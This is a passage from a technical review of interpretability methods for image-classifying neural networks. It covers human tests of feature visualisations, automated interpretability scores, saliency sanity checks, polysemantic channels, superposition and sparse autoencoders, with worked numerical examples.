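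These results depend on using extreme test images. For two of the networks, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the experiment with test photographs from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations on ImageNet, instead of the very top. Accuracy dropped sharply when the reference images were photographs and fell almost to chance when they were synthetic. It was lower still at the 95th and 85th percentiles, which they tested only with photographs as references.

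A unit might respond to different things at high and moderate activations, and reference images from the very top would then be a poor guide to the rest. The researchers think this is unlikely because the activations form a single smooth distribution without a separate peak at the top. This is weak evidence, since responses to several different things can also form one smooth distribution.

The objection that the original experiments tested only extreme activations is therefore correct, but it doesn't help the case for pictures, because people predict less accurately from them when the images are less extreme. A better defence is Cammarata and colleagues' point that strong activations affect the next layer more, although moderate ones are much more common.

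Participants can sometimes answer by elimination, which is another weakness of the comparison between networks. If the weakly activating references include corn and one of the test photographs shows corn, the other is probably the right answer, whatever the unit responds to. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps by replacing the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the unit's ranking, which give little or no information about what excites it. Accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but it was 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer.

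In the 2023 experiment, participants scored 83% on the ResNet-50 and 80% on the transformer. Those scores are 23 and 26 points above the new baselines, so the transformer comes out ahead once the baselines are subtracted. Elimination can't fully explain why photographs did better than synthetic images, because Borowski and colleagues got the same ranking without weakly activating references. But elimination does make small differences between networks unreliable.

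### Automated scores

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with people would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a program that estimates how similar two images look to people. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a test photograph q and a set of reference images E. The strongly and weakly activating test photographs are q₁ and q₂, and the strongly and weakly activating references are E₁ and E₂. The program calculates

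D = [s(q₁, E₁) − s(q₁, E₂)] − [s(q₂, E₁) − s(q₂, E₂)]

and converts D into the probability of a correct choice:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−αD))

Suppose q₁ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.4 to the weak ones, while q₂ has 0.4 and 0.5. Then D = 0.2 − (−0.1) = 0.3. If α is 10, p is 0.95. The unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 pairs of test photographs.

*Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021) found that interpretability metrics calculated without people did not reflect what matters to people, so the new score needed checking against human results. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel set α, the score's only adjustable number, using 5% of the units that people had already judged. Across all those units, the score's correlation with human accuracy was 0.80. Noise in the human results limits the achievable correlation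 to about 0.82.

They also used the score to make predictions before collecting human answers. In GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, they chose the 42 untested units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest. As predicted, 236 new participants did better on the high-scoring units, and worse on the low-scoring ones, than people had done on random units.

They then applied the score to more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. Much of the difference between networks seems to come from a minority of units that score only slightly above chance. When they trained a ResNet-50, its average score rose steeply in the first epoch and then declined as accuracy improved. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, for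 example for colours, and later replaces them with more complex ones.

DreamSim only compares how images look and has no information about the unit, yet it predicts human accuracy almost as well as is possible given the noise. People may therefore be solving the task largely by matching images that look alike. The ResNet-50's units scored above chance even before training, when its weights were random, apparently because many of them responded to colour. A high score means that a unit's top-activating images look similar to each other and different from those that activate it least. People may still be unable to say what the top-activating images have in common, and the unit may not contribute to the classifier's decisions.

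*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes automated measures for a set of examples, including one for how clear their common theme is and one for whether they show several distinct things. User studies compared these measures with human perception.

### Clicking and describing

Colin and colleagues also designed two tasks in which participants can't use elimination. They tested six vision transformers and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. They used features found by sparse autoencoders, which are combinations of units, so the results may not hold for individual units. For each of 559 photographs, they selected the three features with the largest gradient times activation in a simple classifier trained on the network's last layer. These features contribute to an output, whereas the earlier experiments mostly used units chosen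 at random.

Each participant saw a feature's synthetic image, nine top-activating photographs and heat maps of where the feature was active in them. Some participants then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. Others described the feature in a sentence.

A click scores 0.5 if it lands on a point with the average value of the new photograph's heat map, and 1 if it lands on the highest point. If 80% of the map is below average, a click on a point higher than 90% of the map is halfway in rank from the average to the top, so it scores 0.75. Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but random clicks on this map would average only 0.35, because most would land below the average value. Scores are therefore not perfectly comparable between concentrated and diffuse maps.

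The median score, multiplied by 100, was 86 for a transformer trained on labelled ImageNet photographs. For four networks of about the same size, trained on broader data without such labels, it ranged from 71 to 80. For these four networks, people's descriptions also agreed less with one another and matched the images less well. Participants were most confident about one of them, DINOv2, although it had the lowest click score and the least agreement between descriptions. Asking people whether a picture seems clear evidently doesn't show how well they can use it.

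Colin and colleagues tested six networks, too few to establish their conclusion that a network's interpretability is independent of its performance. They found a correlation of −0.48 between click scores and ImageNet accuracy. This was not statistically significant, but it is close to the correlation of about −0.5 that Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel found across 835 networks. The two studies' results are compatible, although they used different measures and different kinds of feature.

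### Predictions and hypotheses

Researchers may use pictures to form hypotheses that they then test by other means, rather than to make quick predictions. Participants in the patch experiment took about 4 to 9 seconds per answer, whereas Cammarata and colleagues spent months on ten curve units. A picture that suggests three explanations can be useful to someone who will test all three, even if it doesn't support a quick and accurate guess. Borowski and colleagues note that prediction is only one way to measure an explanation's usefulness.

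This is a good reason to keep making synthetic images, but not to prefer them to photographs, which were at least as helpful in every comparison on hidden units. Nor does it justify naming a unit from its picture without testing the name further. None of these studies tested the defence directly, which could be done by having researchers write down hypotheses from each kind of picture and counting how many hold up in later experiments.

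## Whether synthetic images are processed like photographs

People predict a unit's response less accurately from synthetic images than from photographs, possibly because the network responds differently to the two kinds of image. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2024), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues looked for such a difference in InceptionV1. They reasoned that if a synthetic image of a cat shows what leads the network to classify photographs as cats, it should activate roughly the same units as those photographs in the layers before the output.

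### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues used the method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert to make synthetic images for units in the final layer. They chose this layer because each of its units stands for a known class. They then ran a synthetic image and a photograph of the same class through the network. In every layer, they ranked each image's activations and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

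A raw correlation is hard to interpret, so they also compared pairs of photographs, some from the same class and some from different classes. With s for the average correlation in a layer, their scale is

similarity = (s_synthetic − s_different) / (s_same − s_different)

Suppose the correlation is 0.30 between two photographs of cats, 0.20 between a photograph of a cat and one of a pizza, and 0.21 between a photograph of a cat and a synthetic cat. The similarity is then (0.21 − 0.20)/(0.30 − 0.20) = 0.1. A similarity of 1 would mean that the synthetic cat resembles photographs of cats as much as they resemble one another, and 0 would mean that it resembles them no more than a photograph of a pizza does.

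Comparing all the photographs in ImageNet's validation set would have taken about 1,800 years of computing. Geirhos and colleagues therefore picked ten classes at random, made ten synthetic images for each, and compared a sample of the pairs. The similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. Two other measures of correlation gave the same result.

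Differences in the early layers may be harmless, since a picture can have unusual edges and colours and still show a cat. But the low values continued into layers that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had described as responding to parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how the network processes photographs.

This conclusion is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports. The comparison ranks every position in a channel separately, which in the largest layer means 802,816 activations (64 channels of 112 × 112 positions). Two images with the same ear in different places will therefore have different rankings. Photographs of one class often share a rough layout, with the object near the middle, while synthetic images tend to repeat parts of the object throughout the picture. The ranking also gives every activation the same weight, although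 a small share of the units may account for most of the class score. Weighting the units by their attribution to the class would have addressed the question more directly.

A reviewer asked whether the synthetic images scored badly because they were unlike the training data. Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the scale with photographs from NINCO, a collection of objects that belong to no ImageNet class. Except in the last few layers, two NINCO photographs of the same kind of object were still much more similar to each other than a synthetic image was to an ImageNet photograph, so unfamiliar objects alone don't explain the result. But NINCO still consists of photographs, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic images may be much further from the training data. Comparing photographs of cats with drawings of cats would be useful. If recognisable drawings also scored near 0, a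 low score would be less specific to feature visualisation.

The experiment covers one network, one visualisation method and units in the final layer. The low similarity in the first two thirds of the layers was found for synthetic images of final-layer units, so it does not show that synthetic images of units in those earlier layers are wrong. For a curve unit in mixed3b, one could compare how the few layers below it process its synthetic image and its top-activating photographs, but Geirhos and colleagues did not try this.

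A high similarity would not prove that a picture correctly shows what a unit responds to, either. In their example, every photograph of a cow also contains grass, and a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic synthetic image of a cow on grass would have a high similarity, but people would still think the unit responds to cows.

### What the highest and lowest points leave open

Geirhos and colleagues also asked whether a person could use perfect visualisations of a unit to predict its activation f(x) on some other image x. Suppose activation maximisation finds the image with the unit's highest activation, the same search in reverse finds the image with the lowest, and the person knows both images and their activations.

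The functions f(x) = x and f(x) = x²⁰ both increase from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1. But at x = 0.8, the first equals 0.8 and the second about 0.01. Someone who knows only the extremes can't tell which function it is, or even whether its value at 0.8 is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

Guessing the midpoint between the highest and lowest activation is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem shows that no way of using the extremes can guarantee anything better. The proof uses two functions like these:

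p(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) and q(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x)

The function p stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises to 1. The function q rises to 1 by x = 0.5 and stays there. Both reach their minimum at x = 0 and their maximum at x = 1, but at x = 0.5 p is 0 and q is 1, so any single prediction for that point must be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. Knowing that the function is monotonic or that it is a small neural network doesn't help, because p and q can both be described that way.

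Knowing a limit on the function's slope helps if the limit is strict enough. If the slope can't exceed 1, the only function that gets from 0 to 1 over this interval is f(x) = x. If the slope can reach 2, both p and q are possible again.

Even with a plain weighted sum of several pixels, the images that give the highest and lowest values can fail to determine the sum's value on other images. If pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, the weights (3, −4, 1) and (1, −4, 3) both give a maximum of 4 at the image (1, 0, 1) and a minimum of −4 at (0, 1, 0). On the image (1, 0, 0), however, they give 3 and 1. The best image depends only on the sign of each weight. Limiting the image's length instead would avoid this problem, because the best image would be proportional to the weights. Geirhos and colleagues note that such restrictions on the image could make weighted sums predictable.

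The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that a misleading function exists for every way of reading the pictures, but not that training ever produces one. Geirhos and colleagues answer that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, though how often networks do learn them is unknown. In the experiments with volunteers, people predicted extreme activations from synthetic images well above chance, which is some evidence that trained units are less misleading than the worst case.

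Researchers can also collect evidence between the two extremes. A single measurement at 0.8 distinguishes x from x²⁰. Similarly, Cammarata and colleagues sorted photographs from the whole range of a curve unit's activations and drew curves with many radii. Top-activating photographs alone are less useful because they also come from the top of the range. But no finite number of measurements gives a guarantee without some assumption about how the function behaves between them.

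If simple functions are easier to predict, people should be better at predicting units whose response is closer to linear. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of InceptionV1 for which human results already existed. They started activation maximisation from photographs and measured how sharply the gradient changed direction from one step to the next. Human accuracy was higher on units with smaller changes at the start of the search (correlation −0.36). Another measure of linearity, the distance between the search path and a straight line, had almost no correlation with human accuracy (0.02). Geirhos and colleagues call the result preliminary.

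The owner of a network can also alter its synthetic images while barely changing its accuracy, so Geirhos and colleagues advise outside auditors not to rely on these images. They recommend using synthetic images to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it.

### Randomising the weights to test saliency maps

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had already used a simple test of this kind in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and checked whether its saliency maps changed. The weights contain everything the network has learned, so a map that stays the same after they are replaced can't explain what the network has learned.

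The gradient of a weighted sum is its list of weights, so changing the weights changes the map. Adebayo and colleagues randomised a deep network's weights in three ways: all at once, cumulatively from the output layer backwards, and in one layer at a time with the others left intact. They also compared a network trained on correct labels with one trained on shuffled labels.

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) summarises results in which the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, among other methods, did not depend on the weights or the training labels. Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative values at every ReLU on the way back to the pixels. Guided Grad-CAM combines the result with a coarse map of the regions that matter to a class. Both produce sharp outlines of objects, but a program that only finds edges can do that too.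 People who judged attribution maps by appearance would have preferred some of the least informative ones.

Methods that leave the gradients unmodified did better. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test and found that the maps changed for every such method. For integrated gradients on an Inception network, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell almost to zero once the last layer had random weights.

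*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes what such a failure means, because the test's outcome depends on the images. If a photograph shows a single object on a plain background, a correct map and an edge map will both show that object. The paper therefore uses images with several objects, only one of which determines the label. For example, one network learned to recognise a shape and another to recognise a digit in the same image. For each network, the maps highlighted the object it had learned to recognise and differed from the maps of a random network. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version of the test.

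The original result shows that a convincing map of a photograph may depend little on what the network has learned, but it doesn't prove that Guided Backpropagation is useless on every task. Passing the test proves even less, since a program that turned the weights into random noise would pass it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to a new kind of vision transformer and takes the large change in its maps as a sign that they highlight what the model sees, but the change shows only that the maps depend on the weights.

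### MACO: fixing the strength of each wave

Two newer methods try to make synthetic images more like photographs. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had built images from waves and adjusted the waves' strengths to suit photographs, but the search could still change those strengths. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found that this did not work well on newer networks. On a vision transformer, the images contained far more fine detail than photographs do. The team had not observed this on older networks such as VGG.

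Their method, MACO, describes each wave by two numbers, a magnitude r for its strength and a phase φ for the position of its crests:

z = r × exp(iφ)

MACO fixes each Fourier magnitude at its average over ImageNet photographs and adjusts only the phases, because people recognise objects mainly by phase. It also crops the image at random and adds noise at each step, whereas the older method needed about a dozen kinds of random change on VGG.

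MACO's constraint rules out excessive fine detail but does not require the image to show an object. An image with random phases satisfies it and looks like cloudy noise. Any object in a MACO image must therefore come from the search for a high activation.

Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the older method on three networks. Six other classifiers recognised 82 to 97% of the MACO images made for a ResNet, but only 20 to 64% of the older method's images. FID, a standard measure of how closely a set of images resembles photographs (lower is better), improved only slightly for the same network, from 318 to 313. People also did better with MACO images than with the older ones in the patch experiment with 174 participants mentioned earlier.

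Fel and colleagues cite an early version of the work by Geirhos and colleagues but do not run its layer-by-layer check, so whether MACO would pass is unknown. Their closest measure is a plausibility score, which measures how far a synthetic image's activations in the intermediate layers are from those of photographs of the same class. MACO reduced this distance from 1,837 to 1,248 on the ResNet. But they give one distance for each network and no distances between photographs, so the result cannot be placed on the check's similarity scale from 0 to 1. It could correspond to a similarity of 0.1 or 0.8 in the middle layers.

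Fel and colleagues' experiments also show that making images look natural can lower the class logit. On one vision transformer, removing the random crops and noise raised the logit from about 5 to 11.7 but made the images less like photographs. The image that excites a unit most may not look natural. They acknowledge that a picture may have to depart from the frequencies of photographs to reveal a feature the network has learned by mistake.

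### VITAL: matching the activations of photographs

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) replaced activation maximisation with a search for an image whose activations in earlier layers have the same distribution as those of real photographs. For a class, they use 50 random training photographs as references. For a hidden unit, they use the patches of photographs that activate it most, taking no more than one from each photograph.

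The program sorts a channel's activations on the synthetic image and on each reference, averages the sorted reference activations at each rank, and changes the synthetic image's pixels to reduce the mean squared difference between the two sorted lists. Suppose a channel with three positions has activations of 5, 1 and 9 on the synthetic image, and the sorted average over the references is 0, 2 and 4. The 1 should then become 0, the 5 should become 2 and the 9 should become 4, so the mean squared difference is (1 + 9 + 25)/3, or about 11.7.

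This discourages repeated patterns. If a channel for ears is highly active at a few positions in photographs but at forty in the synthetic image, most of those forty activations have to fall. But the program doesn't control where the high activations are, so an object's parts can end up in the wrong arrangement. Görgün and colleagues report this problem with an ambulance and a Persian cat.

Reference patches for a hidden unit may also share features that don't affect it. For example, patches showing birds' beaks often contain grass, and matching their activations would add grass to the generated image. VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by its relevance to the chosen unit before matching. It calculates relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that works backward from the unit through the layers below.

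Görgün and colleagues made pictures of ImageNet classes for a ResNet-50 and checked whether the network recognised them. They then gave the pictures to CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text. The comparison included DeepInversion, an older method that raises the class score and matches simpler statistics of the activations.

| Images | Recognised by the ResNet-50 | Recognised by CLIP |
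|---|---|---|
| Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's method | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100.0% | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| Photographs that the ResNet-50 recognises | 100% by selection | 69.1% |

The low figure for MACO is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that six other classifiers recognised most of its images. The two experiments used different versions of the ResNet and different image sizes, so the settings probably matter a great deal. VITAL's lead over DeepInversion on CLIP is more convincing, because both methods produce images that the ResNet-50 recognises and neither used CLIP to make them. Participants in a 58-person study also rated VITAL's images higher.

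Görgün and colleagues applied two measures from research on text labels for units to 90 hidden units. VITAL's pictures activated the units about as strongly as the units' 50 top-activating photographs did, while pictures from MACO and the older method activated them less strongly. This is strange for methods designed to maximise activation, and again suggests that their settings did not suit this network.

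Görgün and colleagues do not report the layer-by-layer check either. They plot activations for five dog breeds in the layer just before the output, and VITAL's images fall in the middle of the photographs of the right breed, but Geirhos and colleagues found the lowest similarity in much earlier layers. VITAL would probably score well in those layers too. This would be weak evidence that its images are processed like photographs, because the method adjusts each image until its activations resemble those of photographs. The check would be more informative in layers that VITAL had not matched.

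The weight test of Adebayo and colleagues raises a more serious problem for the class pictures. To make one for the ResNet-50, VITAL chooses photographs by their label and matches activations in layers below the class unit, so it never uses the class unit's own weights. Replacing those weights with random numbers would leave the picture unchanged, although the network could no longer recognise the class. The picture shows what photographs of the class have in common in the lower layers, but not which of those features the class unit uses.

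The choice of reference photographs also affects the synthetic images. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 photographs of other things to the references for each class, CLIP recognised 47.3% of the synthetic images, down from 66.6%, while the ResNet-50 still recognised almost all of them.

Relevance brings the unit's weights back into the calculation. When Görgün and colleagues added it for the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the picture changed from showing a whole mushroom to showing mainly the cap and the colour of the spores. They describe this as a trade-off between how easily people can understand a picture and how faithful it is to the network. VITAL always uses relevance for hidden units, and they report that participants had low confidence in some of those pictures.

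## Channels that respond to several unrelated things

VITAL averages activations over the image patches that excite a unit most, which makes sense only if those patches have something in common. Some units, however, respond to unrelated things. Unit 4e:55 of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues rule out a subtle shared feature, because feature visualisation shows a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately. The unit is therefore polysemantic, unlike the unit for dogs' heads facing left or right, which responds to two views of the same thing.

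### How pictures and ablation miss a trigger

Activation maximisation moves towards a single local maximum of a unit's activation. Suppose the best image of a cat's face gives a unit an activation of 10 and the best image of a car gives it 8. A search that ends at the higher maximum produces a cat, and the picture gives no sign that the unit also responds to cars.

The nine photographs that most activate a unit can miss one of the things it responds to. If cats and cars excite the unit equally strongly, but 80% of the photographs near the top show cats and the rest show cars, all nine will show cats about 13% of the time (0.8⁹). If every car excites the unit less than the ninth-best cat does, the nine photographs will never include a car.

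Ablating a unit that responds to several unrelated things doesn't show which of them activated it. Suppose such a unit has an activation of 6 and a weight of 0.5 on the logit for "sports car". Setting the unit to zero lowers the logit by 3, whether the 6 came from the front of the car or from a cat sitting beside it, because the later layers receive only the number. Someone who had seen only the picture of a cat might conclude that the classifier uses cats' faces to recognise sports cars. Measuring the effect of ablation on each class separately would show that the unit matters for both cats and cars, but the result could be the same for a unit that detected a feature common to both. To identify the trigger, one has to change the photograph or trace the activation back to earlier layers.

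Polysemantic units also make weights hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if two connected units have five meanings each, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between meanings.

### Three features in two dimensions

Layer mixed4c of InceptionV1 contains a unit that detects cars by the windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, Olah and colleagues found the car signal spread over several units that mainly seem to detect dogs. They suggest that mixing cars with dogs saves units, and that later layers can still tell the two apart because they rarely appear together.

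This is the superposition hypothesis: a layer stores more features than it has units. A feature here is a property of the image, such as the presence of a car, and the layer represents it by a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of activations across several units. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to squeeze a list of features into fewer numbers and then recover it. For three equally common and equally important features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, for example:

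| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat face | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| Car front | −0.87 | 0.5 |
| Clock | 0 | −1 |

An image with only a cat's face gives the activations (0.87, 0.5). To read a feature back, the network multiplies the activations by that feature's row and adds the products. This gives 1 for the cat, −0.5 for the car and −0.5 for the clock. A ReLU then sets the negative values to zero, so the network recovers all three features correctly from two units. Unit 2 looks polysemantic because its activation is 0.5 for both a cat and a car, but the two units together distinguish them.

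If a cat and a car appear together, the activations are (0, 1) and the network detects each feature at half its strength. If all three features appear, the activations cancel and it detects none of them. Superposition therefore works only if features seldom occur together. In the experiments, it appeared when features were rare and the network had a ReLU to remove the interference. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

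A unit can be polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) notes that features may instead be rotated relative to the units. If two features have the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), unit 1 responds to both, even though two units are enough to represent two features separately.

### Splitting a channel by its inputs

If a channel responds to two unrelated things, each probably excites it through different channels in the layer below. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) use this to split such a channel into new ones in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They worked on the layer just before the output of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and first looked for channels that contribute substantially to the logits of at least two classes.

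A channel that contributes to two classes might still detect one thing that both share, such as a dog's ear. To check this, Hesse and colleagues calculated how much every channel in the layer below contributes to that channel for each class. They multiplied activation by gradient and averaged the result over the class's training photographs. They then compared the two lists of contributions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists in the same proportions and 0 for lists with nothing in common. They call the channel polysemantic if the similarity is below 0.5. Channel 1660, which contributes to "digital clock" and "cauliflower", has a similarity of 0.47.

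A small example shows how the division works. Let the channel be

c = 2a + 3b + s

where a is active on clocks, b on cauliflowers and s on both. On a clock with a = 2, b = 0 and s = 1, the contributions are (4, 0, 1). On a cauliflower with a = 0, b = 2 and s = 1, they are (0, 6, 1), and the similarity of the two lists is only 0.04. Hesse and colleagues replace c with three channels:

clock = 2a + s, cauliflower = 3b + s, residual = s

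The network then computes clock + cauliflower − residual, which equals c for every image. The residual is needed because both new channels contain s. The network has to do this calculation before the ReLU, since setting negative values to zero in each channel separately would change the total.

On new photographs of the first class, the first new channel had on average 114% of the original's activation and the second had −9%. On photographs of the second class, the figures were −21% and 125%, and the residual was close to zero for both. (Each pair should add up to about 100% by the formula, but the sums are 105% and 104%, perhaps because of the averaging.) The synthetic image of channel 1660, made with MACO, mixed cauliflower patterns with parts of digital clocks. The images for the new channels were cleaner, but the one for clocks still had faint cauliflower, perhaps because the two channels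 still share many inputs.

Accuracy stays the same by design, which is useful but isn't evidence that the division is correct, because a random division of the weights would also leave the sum unchanged. The activations are better evidence, although they show only that the new channels separate two classes. A channel that responded to the dark casing of a clock rather than its digits would pass the same test. The method also needs class labels, so it can't find two unrelated triggers that occur in the same class. Hesse and colleagues have applied it only to pairs of concepts.

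### Sorting images by the circuit behind them

In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) had already used the same idea without class labels or changes to the network. They took the 100 images that activate a unit most and recorded how much each unit in the layer below contributed to each activation. They then clustered the images by these contributions. For one unit, the groups showed hairy dogs and mazes. A new image goes to the group whose average contributions are closest to its own.

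Dreyer and colleagues call the groups "virtual" neurons. A photograph's group indicates which trigger probably activated the unit, something ablation can't show. But the network contains no separate unit for mazes, so one can't ablate the maze group or make a synthetic image for it in the usual way. The user also has to choose the number of groups, and if that number is two, the program will divide even a unit with a single trigger.

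An older approach sorts the images by the activations of the unit's whole layer. Those activations reflect everything in the photograph, so the approach may separate two photographs because one contains a boat and the other an airplane, even if the unit responds to the vegetation on the horizon in both. When similarity was measured with CLIP, the images within PURE's groups were more alike than those within the older approach's groups. Dreyer and colleagues did not ask people to judge the groups, and they acknowledge that CLIP is only a stand-in for human judgement.

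*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) combines the two methods. Like PURE, it groups a unit's strongest activations by their inputs, but it infers the number of groups from the data. It then builds real subunits by dividing the original weights among them. It splits a weight equally if the weight doesn't clearly belong to one subunit, so the example above becomes 2a + s/2 and 3b + s/2, which add up to c without a residual. DUNE split one unit of the vision transformer DINOv2, which responded to dogs, violins and oceans, into three subunits that were each more coherent.

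### Directions found by sparse autoencoders

Splitting starts from the network's own units. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a new set of directions for a whole layer. It is a small second network that takes the layer's activations x, turns them into a much longer list f and tries to reconstruct x from it:

f = ReLU(W₁(x − b) + c)
x̂ = W₂f + b

Training minimises |x − x̂|² + λ Σfᵢ. The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, pushes the program to use few entries of f for any one image. Each column of W₂ is a direction, and the matching entry of f gives how strongly that direction is present.

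In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton trained autoencoders with eight times as many directions as units on InceptionV1 and tested the directions on drawn arcs. Several responded to curves at orientations between those preferred by the mixed3b curve units. No single unit represents these orientations well, so a study of units alone would have missed these directions.

Unit 359 of the same layer responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder divided it mainly into three directions, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. When Gorton raised λ, the direction that responded to both weakened and the other two strengthened. This supports the view that the unit combines two separate features, but it also shows that the features the autoencoder finds depend on a setting the researcher chooses.

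Gorton examined photographs from ten levels of activation, which avoids the problem of looking only at the strongest activations. However, the results are selected examples, and they show what activates the directions but not how the directions affect a class score. The autoencoders for mixed3b were also trained on only one of the layer's parallel branches. Gorton later found that many features are spread over several branches, so more features probably remain undiscovered.

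### Interventions on directions

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, intervened on such directions in vision transformers. They encode the activations, change one entry of f, reconstruct the activations and add back the original reconstruction error x − x̂. Everything except the changed entry cancels, which leaves

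x′ = x + (fᵢ′ − fᵢ)dᵢ

where dᵢ is the direction. Lowering a "blue plumage" entry from 3 to 0 therefore subtracts three times its direction and leaves the rest of the activations alone.

Stevens and colleagues report that, as they expected, changing features for bird markings changed the predicted species, and suppressing "sand" or "grass" in a program that labels every part of a scene left the other parts intact. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) reports that suppressing chosen features improved performance on three tasks, including resisting typographic attacks, in which a word written in the picture misleads the model.

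A successful intervention shows that a direction matters, but the label given to it can still be wrong. Stevens and colleagues found a direction in DINOv2 that responded to their pictures of Brazil, yet its top-activating ImageNet photographs showed lamps. Heat maps can also mislead, because a transformer mixes information from the whole image into every patch. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) found that the patch where a feature is active is often not the one that causes the activation. One feature seemed to respond to open mouths but also required eyes and a nose. Inserting patches chosen by attribution into an image restored a feature's activation better than inserting the patches where the activation was highest.

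The sign of a direction also matters. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes an experiment on a toy model with known features, in which a learned direction pointed the opposite way from the feature it matched. Pushing the direction upwards appeared to have no effect because a ReLU cut off the result. Anyone who tested only the upward push would have wrongly concluded that the feature had no causal role.

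### What the reconstruction leaves out

Adding the error back ensures that the intervention changes only what the edited entry contributes, but it also leaves part of the network unexplained. If the error contains some of the signal for blue plumage, the classifier can still use that signal after the "blue" entry is set to zero, so a weak effect doesn't prove that blue is unimportant.

The size of an autoencoder's reconstruction error is a poor guide to how much the error affects classification. Suppose two independent activations have standard deviations of 10 and 1, and a class logit is five times the second. An autoencoder that reproduces the first exactly and always replaces the second with its mean captures 100/101 of the variance, or about 99%, but the logit no longer changes from image to image. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) found a related mismatch in CLIP, where the features that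 are prominent in the reconstruction are not necessarily the ones that help with classification.

Bağcı and colleagues measured the loss by replacing DINOv2's activations with reconstructions. In their table, coherence is how similar a unit's top-activating samples are to one another, and predictability is how well a single concept predicts the unit's activation over the whole dataset:

| Representation | Accuracy | Variance captured | Coherence | Predictability |
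|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 84.3% | 100% | 36.2 | 10.5 |
| Basic sparse autoencoder | 77.6% | 47.8% | 19.3 | 10.8 |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 84.3% | 99.97% | 22.6 | 8.1 |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 82.9% | 90.3% | 56.9 | 31.8 |
| DUNE | 84.3% | 100% | 64.9 | 34.1 |

The JumpReLU autoencoder reconstructs the activations almost perfectly, but its directions are less coherent than the original units. The Matching Pursuit autoencoder finds much more coherent directions but loses 1.4 points of accuracy. DUNE does best in this table, but three AI models that judged coherence ranked it second, behind an older linear method that loses six points of accuracy.

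Such disagreements seem to be common. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) used a language model to infer what a direction responds to from captions of image patches, and then to predict its activations on other patches. They scored directions by how well the predictions matched the actual activations, and checked this score in a user study. Standard measures of interpretability did not correlate with the score or with one another, so a high value on one of them is weak evidence that people will understand a direction.

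### The case for single units

Units are part of the network itself, so two researchers who measure unit 4e:55 on the same photograph get the same number, and they can ablate it without training a second model or accounting for reconstruction error. Sparse autoencoders, by contrast, can learn different directions when training starts from different random seeds. Even for a version designed to be stable, Bağcı and colleagues found an average similarity of 87% between the directions from repeated runs, compared with 92% for DUNE's subunits.

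In the Network Dissection experiments, random mixtures of units did much worse than the units themselves, so units are not an arbitrary choice of directions. This makes them a reasonable place to start, though it doesn't show that they are better than directions chosen by an autoencoder.

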